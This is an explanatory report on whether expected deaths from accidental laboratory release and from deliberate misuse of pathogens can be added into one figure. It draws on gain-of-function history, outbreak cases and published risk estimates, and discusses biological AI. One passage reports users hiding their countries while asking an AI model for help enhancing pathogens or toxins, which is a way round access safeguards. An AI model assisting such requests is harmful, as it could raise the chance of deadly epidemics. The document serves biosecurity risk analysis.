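# Adding accidental release and deliberate misuse into one expected-death figure for biological AI

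## What the two pathways are and how expected deaths are counted

People can start an epidemic by accident or on purpose. The accident pathway covers harm from a dangerous biological agent that no one meant to release, for example when a laboratory worker catches an infection without noticing and carries it home. The misuse pathway covers harm from an agent that someone, such as a terrorist or a state, releases deliberately. Epidemics that arise in nature belong to neither pathway.

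Researchers have estimated the risks of both accidental release and deliberate misuse, but in two largely separate debates, each of which leaves out most of what the other covers. In *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014) used the record of accidental laboratory infections to estimate the danger of experiments with enhanced influenza, and left theft and deliberate misuse for later assessment. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, modeled attacks by lone individuals with help from artificial intelligence (AI), and mentioned accidental release only in a list of scenarios outside the model's scope. Writing about AI generally separates misuse from accidents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a broad expert review, puts biological risks under malicious use and malfunctions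 in a separate category, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*. Anyone estimating total expected deaths from human-caused epidemics therefore has to take one figure from each debate, and it is not obvious that the two can be added.

Biosafety measures, such as containment equipment and training, guard against accidents. Biosecurity measures, such as locked stores and checks on staff and customers, guard against theft, diversion and deliberate release. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) make nearly the same distinction in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, but they count any unauthorised creation of a harmful agent as a biosecurity matter and limit biosafety to accidents in legitimate research. An accident in an unauthorised laboratory is hard to classify as either.

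### Expected deaths

The unit in which the two debates could meet is expected deaths. To calculate it, an analyst lists the possible outcomes, multiplies the probability of each (p) by the number of people it would kill (d), and adds up the products:

expected deaths = (p₁ × d₁) + (p₂ × d₂) + …

Take an invented country with two sources of outbreaks. Source A has a one-in-two chance each year of causing an outbreak that kills 200 people. Source B has a one-in-100,000 chance each year of causing a pandemic that kills 10 million. A ledger, meaning a table that records expected deaths from each source in common units, would look like this:

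| Source | Chance per year | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 in 2 | 200 | 100 |
| B | 1 in 100,000 | 10,000,000 | 100 |
| Total | | | 200 |

The two rows have the same expected deaths, 100 a year. Source A would kill about 1,000 people in a typical decade, and officials could soon check the estimate against what happened. Source B has a 99.9 per cent chance of killing nobody for a century, and no plausible period of observation would show whether its estimate was right. Expected deaths are a mean, not the most likely value, so source B can average 100 deaths a year even though there is no year in which it kills 100 people.

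Real sources have more than one possible outcome. If source B also had a one-in-1,000 chance each year of a small outbreak with 500 deaths, its expected annual deaths would rise by 0.5, and the pandemic would still account for more than 99 per cent of the total. Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed when rare extreme outcomes account for much of the mean.

In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, Kaplan and Garrick (1981) described a risk analysis as the answer to three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. They thought it misleading to reduce risk to the mean with the common formula "probability times consequence," because the formula equates a rare large loss with a frequent small one. They wanted analysts to show the whole risk curve, which gives the probability of exceeding each level of damage. On these curves, the chance of more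 than 1,000 deaths in a year is zero for A and one in 100,000 for B.

Kaplan and Garrick also say that the categories must be mutually exclusive, so that no event is counted twice, and that scenarios nobody has thought of need a category with its own probability, since any list is incomplete. They distinguish frequency, which comes from counting repeated trials, from probability, which is a numerical degree of belief. Estimates of accident risk can use some frequencies, because laboratories record infections among their staff, but estimates for a type of attack that has never succeeded rest almost entirely on degree of belief. Kaplan and Garrick thought numbers were still worth using in such cases, because probability is the only tool left when there is too little data.

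### Gain-of-function research and the 2014 funding pause

The debate about accidents developed around gain-of-function research. The U.S. Government (2014), in a Q&A for scientists, defined the term broadly as any change to an organism that gives it a new or stronger activity. The controversy is about a narrower set of experiments, those expected to make a pathogen more transmissible or more virulent. Lipsitch and Inglesby therefore thought the broad term misleading and wrote instead about "potential pandemic pathogens", microbes likely both to cause serious disease in people and to spread efficiently among them. Researchers do these experiments to learn whether viruses in nature could acquire the same traits and, if so, to give vaccine makers and health agencies more time to prepare.

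Gain-of-function research became a public issue in 2012, after two groups made the H5N1 bird flu virus able to pass through the air between ferrets. A year-long moratorium on H5N1 research followed (Akst, *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research*). In 2014, the US government's own laboratories had a series of safety lapses. The National Institutes of Health, the government's medical research agency, gave those lapses as the reason the government reconsidered the research's risks and benefits in its notice *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2014).

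On 17 October 2014 the U.S. Government (2014) stopped new funding for projects that might reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals, or more transmissible among them through the air. It also halted existing work that it funded by contract and asked grant-holders to pause theirs voluntarily. The pause was narrow. NIH at first identified 18 projects that it might affect, while Lipsitch and Inglesby counted more than 250 active NIH projects with one of these viruses or coronaviruses in the title. Tests on naturally occurring viruses could continue unless they were likely to enhance the viruses, and purely computational studies were also exempt. The exemption for computational studies attracted little notice in 2014 but covers the kind of work biological AI now does. Officials planned to finish their review within a year, but the pause lasted until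 December 2017.

With the pause, the government named both biosafety and biosecurity as its concerns and asked its advisers to propose methods for an "objective and rigorous assessment of risks and potential benefits". Lipsitch and Inglesby argued that two years of qualitative argument had settled nothing, and that people without a personal stake in the outcome should produce a quantitative estimate. To show that this was possible, they calculated expected deaths per laboratory-year, meaning one laboratory doing a given kind of work for one year.

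For misuse, they asked for estimates of the chance that an insider or an intruder would steal an enhanced strain, and of the chance that someone would use published results to recreate it elsewhere. They thought theft very unlikely at most laboratories but pointed out that scientists had used pathogens from their own laboratories to do harm before. They also noted that published knowledge stays available for good, so the danger from one year's experiment does not end with that year. This complicates any count of expected deaths that includes misuse, because accident risk can be estimated per laboratory-year, while the analyst has to choose the period over which to count misuse of published results.

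In December 2015 the consultancy Gryphon Scientific gave the government the numbers it had sought, in a 1,001-page risk-benefit analysis produced under a $1.1 million contract. *GOF risk-benefit analysis unveiled ahead of NSABB debate*, an article from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease news service at the University of Minnesota, reports that the analysts treated accidents and biosecurity as separate tasks. They split biosecurity into malicious acts against laboratories and misuse of published research, because each needed its own method.

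### Biological AI

The misuse debate now centres on biological AI, which includes both general language models used for biology and biological design tools. Language models, such as the one behind ChatGPT, are trained mostly on text written by people and respond in text. Biological design tools are trained on biological data, such as protein or gene sequences, and propose new sequences.

Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, introduced the distinction between language models and biological design tools because they affect danger differently. Sandbrink argued that language models let more people do what only specialists could do before, by explaining technical subjects, helping with failed experiments and perhaps in time directing laboratory robots. They may also make biological weapons seem more attainable than they are, which could lead to more attempts. Design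 tools chiefly help people who are already expert, and Sandbrink feared that they would make possible pathogens much worse than any now known. In a count of expected deaths, language models mainly affect the probability that some attack succeeds, while design tools mainly affect the number of deaths if one does. Combining the two could raise both.

Sandbrink's distinction between two effects has held up better than the sorting of products by effect. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026), which summarises a June 2025 meeting of more than 50 experts, keeps both effects under the names diffusion and amplification. But the two kinds of software have begun to merge. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, general-purpose AI agents can now operate specialised biological tools, and developers are adding chat interfaces that let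 inexpert users run them. Little research exists on how much this widens access, and its effect on overall risk is unclear. Chan and colleagues also report that, in one case, Claude, a general language model, designed new proteins on its own that worked in laboratory tests. "Lowers barriers" and "raises the ceiling" therefore describe effects, and one system may have either or both.

The size of these effects is disputed. Chan and colleagues review a randomised study in which 153 participants tried laboratory tasks related to virology. Access to language models from mid-2025 did not significantly improve novices' ability to complete the tasks, though it brought modest gains on intermediate steps. In a 2026 study of computer tasks, novices with a language model were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Language models therefore seem to help novices much more with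 computer tasks than with laboratory work. Critics of the laboratory result think it understates the danger because hands-on skill is less of an obstacle than people suppose. The models in that study are also well behind those of late 2026. Chan and colleagues found no published study in which AI designed a new human pathogen from start to finish and experiments confirmed the design.

### The AI increment and the sum

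Some danger of attack existed before any of these systems did. The AI increment is the part that AI adds: expected deaths with a given AI capability available, minus expected deaths without it. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, who want to make the danger thresholds of AI companies comparable, write the calculation out. For each type of attack, expected harm per year is

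N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts per year, P the probability that an attempt succeeds, and h the harm from a success. The increment is the value of this product with AI minus its value without AI, summed over all types of attack.

Because the factors multiply, changes in them compound. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one attempt occurs every ten years, one attempt in 100 succeeds, and a success kills 100,000 people. Expected deaths are 0.1 × 0.01 × 100,000, or 100 a year. If AI doubles both the number of attempts and their chance of success, expected deaths rise to 400 a year, an AI increment of 300.

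For biology, Anterola and colleagues apply the formula only to misuse and don't calculate a result, because they judge the evidence too thin. Righetti estimates that a hypothetical future AI that passes certain capability tests would add 12,000 expected deaths a year from lone attackers.

The subtraction can also be applied to accidents. If AI leads more people to handle dangerous organisms, it may cause more accidents. If it improves training or catches mistakes early, it may prevent some, which could make the accident part of the increment negative. The gain-of-function estimates measure the whole danger of a type of laboratory work, not the change that a new technology makes to it. Adding Righetti's 12,000 to a figure for laboratory accidents would therefore combine a change with a total.

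The first question is whether an analyst may add expected deaths from the accident pathway to those from the misuse pathway, provided that both figures refer to the same period, population and state of AI, and no event is counted in both. If so, the second question is whether the sum informs or misleads the people who use it. A government that saw only the total of 200 in the invented ledger would not know that half of it came from a danger it could watch and half from one it might not see until it was too late.

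## Which events count as accidents and which as misuse

An analyst can add estimates for accidental release and deliberate misuse only if each outbreak counts as one or the other, not both. Health agencies already sort outbreaks into natural, accidental and deliberate. *Four moral models of global health security* quotes those words from the 2024 framework of the Global Health Security Agenda, an international partnership against infectious disease. But "deliberate" can describe either the release of an agent or the project that produced it, so an unintended leak from a weapons factory could be counted in either category.

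### Purpose and release

Human intentions matter at two points. Someone makes or keeps a dangerous agent, either for a peaceful purpose such as research or for use as a weapon. Later the agent infects people, either because someone wanted it to or because something went wrong. Either purpose can go with either kind of release, which gives four combinations:

| | Nobody intended the release | Someone intended the release |
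|---|---|---|
| **Peaceful purpose** | Laboratory accident (SARS, Beijing, 2004) | Diversion (anthrax letters, United States, 2001) |
| **Hostile purpose** | Weapons accident (anthrax, Sverdlovsk, 1979) | Planned attack (anthrax, Tokyo, 1993) |

Diversion here means taking an agent from peaceful work and attacking people with it. The planned attack in the table is the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo's attempt to spread anthrax in Tokyo, which infected nobody.

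*High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* (Manheim and Lewis, 2022) uses a similar grid, with 71 events each coded by type of programme and type of event. Manheim and Lewis label an accident as part of a weapons programme only where the site is known for such work, and as research where the details are unknown, so a leak from a secret weapons laboratory would appear in their data as a research accident. Only two entries combine a weapons programme with an accident, and one of those, a 1999 outbreak that killed six people in the Russian town of Oblivskaya, rests on an allegation.

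### Six test cases

In 2004 two researchers at China's National Institute of Virology in Beijing caught SARS at work. Sources differ on whether the virus spread to six or eleven other people, and it killed one researcher's mother. The institute was studying the virus and nobody meant to release it, so this would count as an accident under any definition.

An infection from a laboratory counts as an accident if nobody intended it, even if no one can identify a mistake. Janet Parker, a medical photographer who died of smallpox in Birmingham, England, in 1978, worked one floor above a smallpox laboratory and apparently never entered it. Nobody knows how the virus reached her. Manheim and Lewis also quote an earlier review that found no direct cause for most laboratory infections.

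Sverdlovsk was harder to classify. In April 1979 people in this Soviet city began dying of anthrax, which officials blamed on contaminated meat. Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994), in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, used an official list of 68 dead, interviews with families and old weather records to trace the outbreak. They found that 60 of the 66 victims they could map had been in a narrow strip running downwind from a military microbiology facility, and concluded that spores had escaped from it on 2 April. The facility's officials said they had been developing a vaccine, but the researchers could not establish why the facility had the spores or what caused the release.

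Later accounts explain why there was anthrax at Sverdlovsk. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* (Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues, 2026) describes an anthrax production plant where workers removed a clogged exhaust filter and did not replace it, and Manheim and Lewis write that the anthrax was for missiles. Sverdlovsk was therefore a weapons accident, but in 1994 a careful reader could not have ruled out a laboratory accident. Investigators can use maps and wind records to work out where an agent escaped, but they usually need documents, defectors or a confession to learn why someone had it.

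In 2001, letters containing anthrax spores killed five people and sickened 17 others in the United States. The Justice Department closed its investigation after concluding that Bruce Ivins had acted alone. *The Amerithrax Case*, a court-authorised report on his mental health by the Expert Behavioral Analysis Panel, describes Ivins as a microbiologist at the US Army's institute for infectious diseases. He died before the investigation closed, and no court tried the case. The National Academies reviewed the science and discussed how hard it was to quantify the genetic link between the spores in the letters and the laboratory stock investigators named as their source. It is therefore safer to say that investigators attributed the attack to Ivins than to say that he carried it out.

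If the attribution is right, the letters were a diversion. By Manheim and Lewis' account, Ivins stole a sample that the laboratory kept for defensive research and grew more anthrax from it for the letters, so the purpose changed from peaceful to hostile. The grid has to classify purpose at a single moment, and the moment before the theft is the most useful because it identifies the kind of institution whose controls failed. Manheim and Lewis coded the attack's programme type as "non-state", which describes the attacker but omits that the anthrax came from a government laboratory.

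The 1977 influenza could belong in at least three of the four cells. An H1N1 virus that had disappeared from humans in 1957 returned and infected millions of people. Its genes were nearly identical to those of strains from about 1950, as if it had been frozen since then, and *The Reemergent 1977 H1N1 Strain and the Gain-of-Function Debate* (2015) calls a natural origin improbable for that reason. Manheim and Lewis consider three explanations reasonable: deliberate use, an accident in weapons work or related research, and infection from a live vaccine.

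Most of the evidence favours an accident. Dhawan and colleagues note that many samples of the virus were sensitive to temperature, a trait researchers select for when developing live influenza vaccines. Some samples lacked the trait, which may mean that the virus escaped partway through the selection. *The Growing Phenomenon of ‘Frozen’ Virus Genome Sequences* also names a laboratory accident or a vaccine trial as the likeliest source, though Chinese and Soviet virologists denied an accident at the time. Manheim and Lewis coded the event as an accident in a programme of unclear type, even though they leave deliberate use open in their text. How the 1977 influenza is classified determines whether most of the infections in their dataset count as accident or misuse, because no other outbreak on their list infected more than thousands of people.

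The vaccine explanation also shows that the word "release" is ambiguous. In a trial of a live vaccine, doctors give people the virus on purpose but do not want it to spread. Similarly, a Soviet weapons test in 1971 dispersed smallpox on an island in the Aral Sea. The virus reached a nearby ship, infected passengers or crew carried it ashore, and the authorities quarantined thousands of people and vaccinated more than 50,000. The testers meant to release the smallpox, but as far as anyone knows they did not mean to infect the people on the ship. The grid works better if a release counts as intended only when someone meant to infect people in the way that started the outbreak. By that standard, the Aral Sea outbreak was a weapons accident, and a vaccine virus that spread from a trial would be a laboratory accident.

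No historical case on the list involves an attacker who infects himself too early, so suppose a man is growing a virus for an attack next month. He catches it while working on it and infects his neighbours before he knows he is ill. This is a weapons accident, like Sverdlovsk on a much smaller scale, because he had a hostile purpose but did not intend this outbreak. If he instead notices he is ill and goes out into crowds to infect them, it is misuse, because he has started his planned attack early.

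Models of misuse treat this man inconsistently. The formula of Anterola and colleagues counts harm only from attempts that succeed, so it leaves out the deaths among his neighbours if an analyst treats his attempt as a failure because he never carried out his plan. Righetti's model accounts for whether would-be attackers try to make a virus, whether they can, whether anyone stops them, and whether the attack grows into an epidemic. If he would have gone on to attack, the model already includes him, and an analyst who adds his accident separately counts him twice. But his accident needs its own entry if the police would have arrested him the following week, because the model then leaves him out.

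The last case is the gray-zone actor, someone who works with dangerous material outside normal oversight and whose intent is benign or ambiguous. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* gives hobbyists, under-resourced laboratories and newcomers without biosafety capacity as examples, and predicts that AI will increase their number. If a hobbyist follows an AI system's advice, grows a virus out of curiosity and falls ill, the grid classes this as a laboratory accident, because the purpose was peaceful and nobody intended the infection. Chan and colleagues would treat the same project as a biosecurity matter from the start, because nobody authorised it. Two analysts could therefore agree on the facts and still enter the illness under different pathways.

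Ambiguous intent is harder to deal with than benign intent. *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026) mentions five cases, disclosed by the AI company Anthropic, in which users hid their countries while asking its model Claude for help with enhancing pathogens or toxins. People might do this to conceal a weapons project, or to get around an access restriction while pursuing research they regard as legitimate. The requests do not belong in a count of outbreaks, because a request does not itself infect anyone, but they do bear on the probability of a future outbreak. An analyst who cannot tell from the requests alone what the users wanted has to allow for both an accident and an attack.

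### Accidental release from a deliberate programme

In Axios' *A convergence of biological risks* (August 2026), Ashish Jha said he worried most about a weapons accident, "an accidental release from a deliberate program", rather than a state's decision to use a biological weapon. Jha coordinated the Biden administration's response to COVID-19 and has since founded a company that aims to detect biological threats, so he has a commercial interest in the subject as well as experience of it.

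His worry has some historical support. A review of records from the US weapons programme found 423 infections among its staff between 1943 and 1969, and three people died after separate accidents in 1951, 1959 and 1964. The public learned of the deaths only when Congress pressed the Army towards the end of the Vietnam War. Since the Biological Weapons Convention came into force in 1975, any state with such a programme has had a further reason to hide its accidents. The US intelligence community judges in its 2026 threat assessment, quoted by Axios, that China, North Korea and Russia probably retain the ability to produce and use traditional biological agents. A weapons programme can cause an outbreak by accident even if its government never decides to attack.

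The same history gives little basis for a probability, and Jha did not give one. Many of the 423 infections happened before modern safety equipment and vaccines came into routine use, and Manheim and Lewis think accidents in weapons laboratories are almost certainly less likely now. They consider the risk proportional to the number and size of the remaining programmes, which nobody outside those programmes knows. Sverdlovsk is the only well-documented weapons accident since 1975, and it is weak evidence about pandemics because anthrax does not normally pass from person to person.

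Existing estimates that would count Jha's scenario are also hard to find. Lipsitch and Inglesby calculated the danger from research laboratories that work with enhanced influenza, not from weapons programmes. Righetti's taxonomy of threats would cover the scenario, because it lists Sverdlovsk as an example of accidental release. But Righetti's model covers only attacks, and only those by individuals or groups of up to five people, so it excludes the scenario on both counts.

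Broader forecasts may include leaks from weapons laboratories without showing how much they contribute to the total. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the chance of a "human-caused epidemic" with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3 per cent a year. An epidemic caused by such a leak would fit that description, but the institute presented its survey as a study of bioweapon use, so some of the experts may have considered only attacks.

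Estimates for "engineered" pandemics use a different criterion, which is whether the pathogen was engineered. *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse?* cites several, including the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a 3 per cent chance of an existential catastrophe from an engineered pandemic in the next 100 years. It explains that such a pandemic could begin with a leak or an attack. A leak from a weapons programme would therefore count if the programme had engineered the pathogen, but not if it was storing a natural strain.

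Asking separate questions about accidents and misuse does not guarantee that forecasters will classify a bioweapons accident the same way. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* describes a forecasting tournament in which participants gave one forecast for pathogens that escape from laboratories and another for the use of bioweapons. Some participants might count a bioweapons accident as a laboratory escape. Others might leave it out of both forecasts because they think of laboratories as places of research and of "use" as intentional.

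### Counting an event twice or not at all

These gaps and overlaps have a common cause: one analyst sorts events by purpose and another sorts them by release. An invented country with 100 expected deaths a year shows the effect:

| | Nobody intended the release | Someone intended the release | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Peaceful purpose** | 45 | 20 | 65 |
| **Hostile purpose** | 10 | 25 | 35 |
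| **Total** | 55 | 45 | 100 |

Suppose a laboratory regulator estimates 65 expected deaths from peaceful laboratories, including those that follow a theft, and a counter-terrorism office estimates 45 from all deliberate releases. The sum, 110, includes the 20 deaths from diversion twice and leaves out the 10 deaths from weapons accidents.

Suppose instead that the regulator counts every unintended release and gets 55, while the counter-terrorism office counts everything that hostile projects might cause and gets 35. The total of 90 counts weapons accidents twice and omits diversions. In both examples, the error in the total equals the difference between the deaths from diversion and the deaths from weapons accidents. If those two figures were equal, the total would be correct by luck, but both offices would still be wrong about where the danger came from.

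Gryphon Scientific's analysis for the US government covered malicious acts against laboratories as well as accidents, so adding a general estimate of bioterrorism to it may count harm from stolen pathogens twice. Dhawan and colleagues include Sverdlovsk, a weapons accident, among 70 accidental laboratory leaks. An analyst who takes an accident rate from their list and then adds the expected harm from weapons programmes may count such accidents twice.

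Adding Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate to Righetti's produces a different error, because some deaths fall outside both. In the invented country, adding an estimate of laboratory accidents alone to one of planned attacks alone would give 70 deaths and miss 30. If a researcher stole an enhanced influenza strain and released it, neither figure would include the victims. Lipsitch and Inglesby left theft for later assessment. Righetti names Ivins as an example of a lone attacker, but the model counts people who try to make a virus, not people who steal an existing one.

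Double counting can also begin in the records. Manheim and Lewis drew on overlapping sources, some of which give neither the place nor the date of an infection, so two reports may describe the same event. Their list also includes missing specimens, such as three mice that disappeared from a plague laboratory in New Jersey in 2004. A biosafety analyst might treat the missing mice as a lapse in handling, and a biosecurity analyst as a possible theft. Both can reasonably use the incident to estimate probabilities, but it should not appear in a table of deaths because nobody died of it.

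### A rule for the ledger

To avoid both errors, an analyst can count outbreaks rather than people, laboratories or lapses. An outbreak belongs to the misuse pathway if someone meant to infect people in the way that started it, and to the accident pathway otherwise. The analyst records the purpose for which someone held the agent as a second label, which doesn't affect the pathway. Jha's scenario is then an accident with an agent held for a hostile purpose, and the anthrax letters were misuse of an agent that a laboratory held for a peaceful purpose.

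Intent at release is a better main division than purpose for estimating probabilities, because accidents happen at some rate as long as the work goes on, while an attack also requires someone to decide on it. There is still a case for sorting by purpose first. A weapons programme may choose agents for their power to kill, and safety inspectors cannot visit a programme whose existence is officially denied. Weapons accidents may therefore have more in common with attacks than with a researcher's infection, both in how many people they kill and in what might prevent them. The purpose label keeps this information available to anyone who needs it.

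When the origin of a past outbreak is uncertain, the analyst can divide the outbreak between categories according to the probability of each explanation. Someone who thinks it 90 per cent likely that the 1977 influenza began with an accident, and 10 per cent likely that someone released it to cause harm, would enter nine-tenths of an outbreak under accidents and one-tenth under misuse. Entering a whole outbreak under each would count it twice. Some outbreaks, such as COVID-19, also need a share for natural origin. A joint study by the World Health Organization and China in 2021 called a laboratory incident extremely unlikely, but the dispute continued, according to *The vital importance of a web of prevention for effective biosafety*.

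Under this rule, the accident pathway includes secret weapons laboratories and hobbyists' garages, and nobody has a reliable count of either. Until someone estimates them, their entries in the ledger should be marked "not estimated", because anyone adding up the column will read a blank as zero.

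## Estimating deaths from accidental release

Existing accident estimates cover only the part of the pathway that has records: known research laboratories, some of which must report infections among their staff. For each laboratory-year of work with enhanced influenza, Lipsitch and Inglesby multiplied three numbers:

expected deaths = chance of an infection × take-off probability × deaths in a pandemic

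The take-off probability is the chance that a first infection grows into an epidemic. Lipsitch and Inglesby assumed that an influenza epidemic, once widespread, would become a pandemic, because nobody has ever stopped one at that stage.

### The calculation

The infection figure comes from US laboratories that hold select agents, which are pathogens and toxins that the government regulates as especially dangerous. Between 2004 and 2010 these laboratories reported four infections at biosafety level 3, the second-highest of four grades of containment, over about 2,044 laboratory-years of operation. That is 0.2 per cent per laboratory-year, or about one infection every 500 laboratory-years.

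Lipsitch and Inglesby used a range of 5 to 60 per cent for the probability of take-off, based on several mathematical models. Multiplying the two figures gives a 0.01 to 0.1 per cent chance that a year's work in one laboratory starts a pandemic.

Deaths in a pandemic depend on how many people catch the virus and what share of them die. Influenza pandemics have infected 24 to 38 per cent of the world's population, which was about 7 billion in 2014. The share who would die is much harder to estimate. Lipsitch and Inglesby assumed it would be 1 per cent for a greatly weakened virus and 60 per cent for one as deadly as H5N1 bird flu had been among known human cases.

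Because of a multiplication error, the original article put the resulting death toll at 2 million to 1.4 billion. Its inputs give about 17 million to 1.6 billion, and a 2015 erratum corrected the range to 20 million to 1.6 billion. The high end of the final estimate rose from 1.4 million to 1.6 million expected deaths per laboratory-year. The low end stayed at 2,000, which was already 0.01 per cent of 20 million rather than of 2 million.

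| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an infection per laboratory-year | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Take-off probability | 5% | 60% |
| Chance of a pandemic per laboratory-year (rounded) | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Deaths in a pandemic | 20 million | 1.6 billion |
| Expected deaths per laboratory-year | 2,000 | 1.6 million |

The top of the range is 800 times the bottom. Most of the gap comes from the share of infected people who die, which varies by a factor of 60. Take-off varies by a factor of 12, and the share of the world infected varies by a factor of less than two.

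The ends of the range come from setting every uncertain input to its lowest value or every one to its highest, so neither is a mean. To calculate expected deaths, an analyst would also have to estimate how likely each value is. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that an escaped virus kills 1 per cent of the people it infects, and a 10 per cent chance that it kills 60 per cent. The mean is then 6.9 per cent, and nearly nine-tenths of it comes from the less likely case. Two analysts who agreed on everything else could reach estimates of expected deaths that differ several-fold because one thought the deadlier case a little more likely.

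Lipsitch and Inglesby also estimated the infection rate from a second source. Staff in the level 3 laboratories of the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases had three infections in 634,500 hours of work between 1982 and 2003, or about one for every 100 full-time years. At that rate, expected deaths are roughly 10,000 to 10 million for each full-time worker-year. The gap between the two sources is larger when both rates are calculated per person. About 10,000 people a year had access to select agents, so the four infections in the first source amount to one for every 17,500 person-years, a rate more than 150 times lower. Some of the difference probably comes from people who had access but rarely entered the laboratory. Even so, the infection rate is the best-documented number in the calculation, and it depends heavily on whether the analyst counts laboratories, people or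 hours.

### From one infection to an epidemic

The most detailed model behind the take-off range is a simulation by Merler, Ajelli and colleagues (2013), in *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*. They built a virtual population from census data, assigned its members to households, schools and workplaces, and infected one laboratory worker in Rotterdam. They ran each scenario 1,000 times and counted an escape as contained if the disease disappeared within five months and infected fewer than 1,000 people.

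In many runs, the escaped pathogen died out on its own because the first few patients happened to infect nobody. How often this happened depended on the reproduction number, the average number of people one patient infects when nobody is immune. Without countermeasures, an outbreak followed in about 25 per cent of runs at a reproduction number of 1.1 and in more than 80 per cent at numbers above 2.

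Merler and colleagues then added countermeasures: closing the laboratory, quarantining its workers' households, tracing contacts and shutting most schools within 30 kilometres for three weeks. The chance of an outbreak fell below 10 per cent for reproduction numbers under 1.5, roughly the level of the 2009 influenza pandemic. They thought containment was much less likely to succeed for a virus as transmissible as the 1918 influenza, with a reproduction number of 1.8 or more. At the lower reproduction numbers, an escape from a laboratory in rural Wales was three to five times less likely to start an outbreak than an escape from one in London.

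When containment failed at the lower reproduction numbers, it was usually because nobody had noticed the escape. The chance of this was as high as 5 per cent if health workers detected 60 per cent of infections among close contacts, and 15 per cent if they detected 40 per cent. This range, which some later writers have treated as the probability of a pandemic, leaves out escapes that the authorities notice but cannot control. Those escapes become more common as the virus becomes more transmissible, so 15 per cent may be too low for a virus like that of 1918.

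The simulation included no drugs or vaccines, which might have helped. But Merler and colleagues assumed that doctors near a laboratory would be more alert than usual and that countermeasures would start three days after the first warning. They also assumed that the outbreak had a single known starting point, and noted that this cannot be assumed when modeling bioterrorist attacks.

### Why this method suits accidents

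The calculation starts from an observed rate of infection among laboratory workers. These infections happen often enough to count, and the estimate of 0.2 per cent would change if the count did. Exposure can also be counted. Twenty similar laboratories should have about twice as many infections as ten, so an analyst can scale the figure up or down without knowing anything about the people who work there.

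In an accidental release, nobody is trying to defeat the safeguards. When a laboratory installs better cabinets, nobody looks for a way around them, and last year's accident rate is a fair guide to next year's if conditions stay the same. The risk also falls when the work stops. A government that pauses ten laboratories for a year avoids ten laboratory-years of risk, although stored samples can still escape. The influenza virus that spread in 1977 had apparently been in a freezer for more than twenty years.

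These advantages apply mainly to the first of the three factors. No enhanced influenza virus has escaped and started an epidemic, so the take-off probability comes from models and the death toll is based on natural pandemics. The four infections are not a close match for enhanced influenza either, because none of the infections that laboratories reported to the select agent register in those seven years involved a virus.

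Records of past outbreaks are little help in estimating take-off. Of the 70 laboratory leaks from 1901 to 2024 that Dhawan and colleagues collected, 80 per cent caused cases in the community and 41 per cent caused deaths. But people are more likely to report and remember leaks that reach the public, so these percentages can't be used as the chance that an infected worker passes a disease on. The select agent register is closer to a full count of infections, and Merler and colleagues note that none of the 11 it recorded between 2004 and 2010, across all biosafety levels, spread to anyone else.

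Lipsitch and Inglesby called their calculation illustrative and gave reasons why it might be too high. Most laboratories doing these experiments have stricter containment than ordinary level 3. Vaccines and antiviral drugs might protect the workers. The virus might kill fewer than 1 per cent of the people it infects, and a virus that spreads among laboratory animals may not spread among people. Researchers might also add genetic features that make a strain spread less easily in humans.

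They also thought the rate might be too low. The four infections all happened at level 3, but the 2,044 laboratory-years include laboratories at levels 2 and 4, because separate figures were not public. If only half of those years were at level 3, the true rate would be 0.4 per cent. Other countries may also have weaker standards than the United States. Their last reason was that a pandemic also causes illness and economic loss, but this would not change the number of expected deaths.

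### Fouchier's estimate for his own laboratory

Ron Fouchier, a virologist at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam, led one of the two groups that had made H5N1 spread through the air between ferrets. In January 2015 he replied, in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, that the historical average was a poor guide to the risk at a laboratory like his. His staff handled the virus only inside airtight cabinets, through built-in gloves. They worked in pairs when handling animals, were vaccinated against the strain under study, took antiviral drugs after any incident, and went into quarantine if they might have been exposed. He estimated how much each measure reduced the risk and multiplied those reductions together.

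| Fouchier's step | Adjustment | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No viral infections in 70,000 person-years | starting point | under 14 in a million per person-year |
| Better equipment, training and procedures | divide by 10 | 1.4 in a million |
| Vaccination, 65% effective | multiply by 0.35 | 0.5 in a million |
| Antiviral drugs, 80% effective | multiply by 0.2 | 0.1 in a million |
| Ten people with access | multiply by 10 | 1 in a million per laboratory-year |
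| Published take-off probability | starting point | 5% to 60% |
| Vaccinated and treated workers shed less virus | divide by 100 | 0.05% to 0.6% |
| Quarantine leaves one contact at most | divide by 100 | 0.0005% to 0.006% |
| Virus adapted to ferrets, not people | divide by 2 | 0.00025% to 0.003% |

On these figures, someone in his laboratory would be infected less than once in a million years, and an infection would spread to other people less than once in 33 billion years. He called the second probability negligible, since the Earth is only about 5 billion years old. He also thought the published death tolls were unrealistic, because many mild H5N1 infections may have gone unrecorded, but he did not offer his own estimate.

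Fouchier's estimate of the chance of a pandemic is about 40 million times lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's. His infection rate is 2,000 times lower, and his probability that an infection leads to a pandemic is 20,000 times lower, so most of the disagreement is about what happens after a worker is infected. His estimate is so low that even a pandemic that killed 1.6 billion people would give at most 0.05 expected deaths per laboratory-year.

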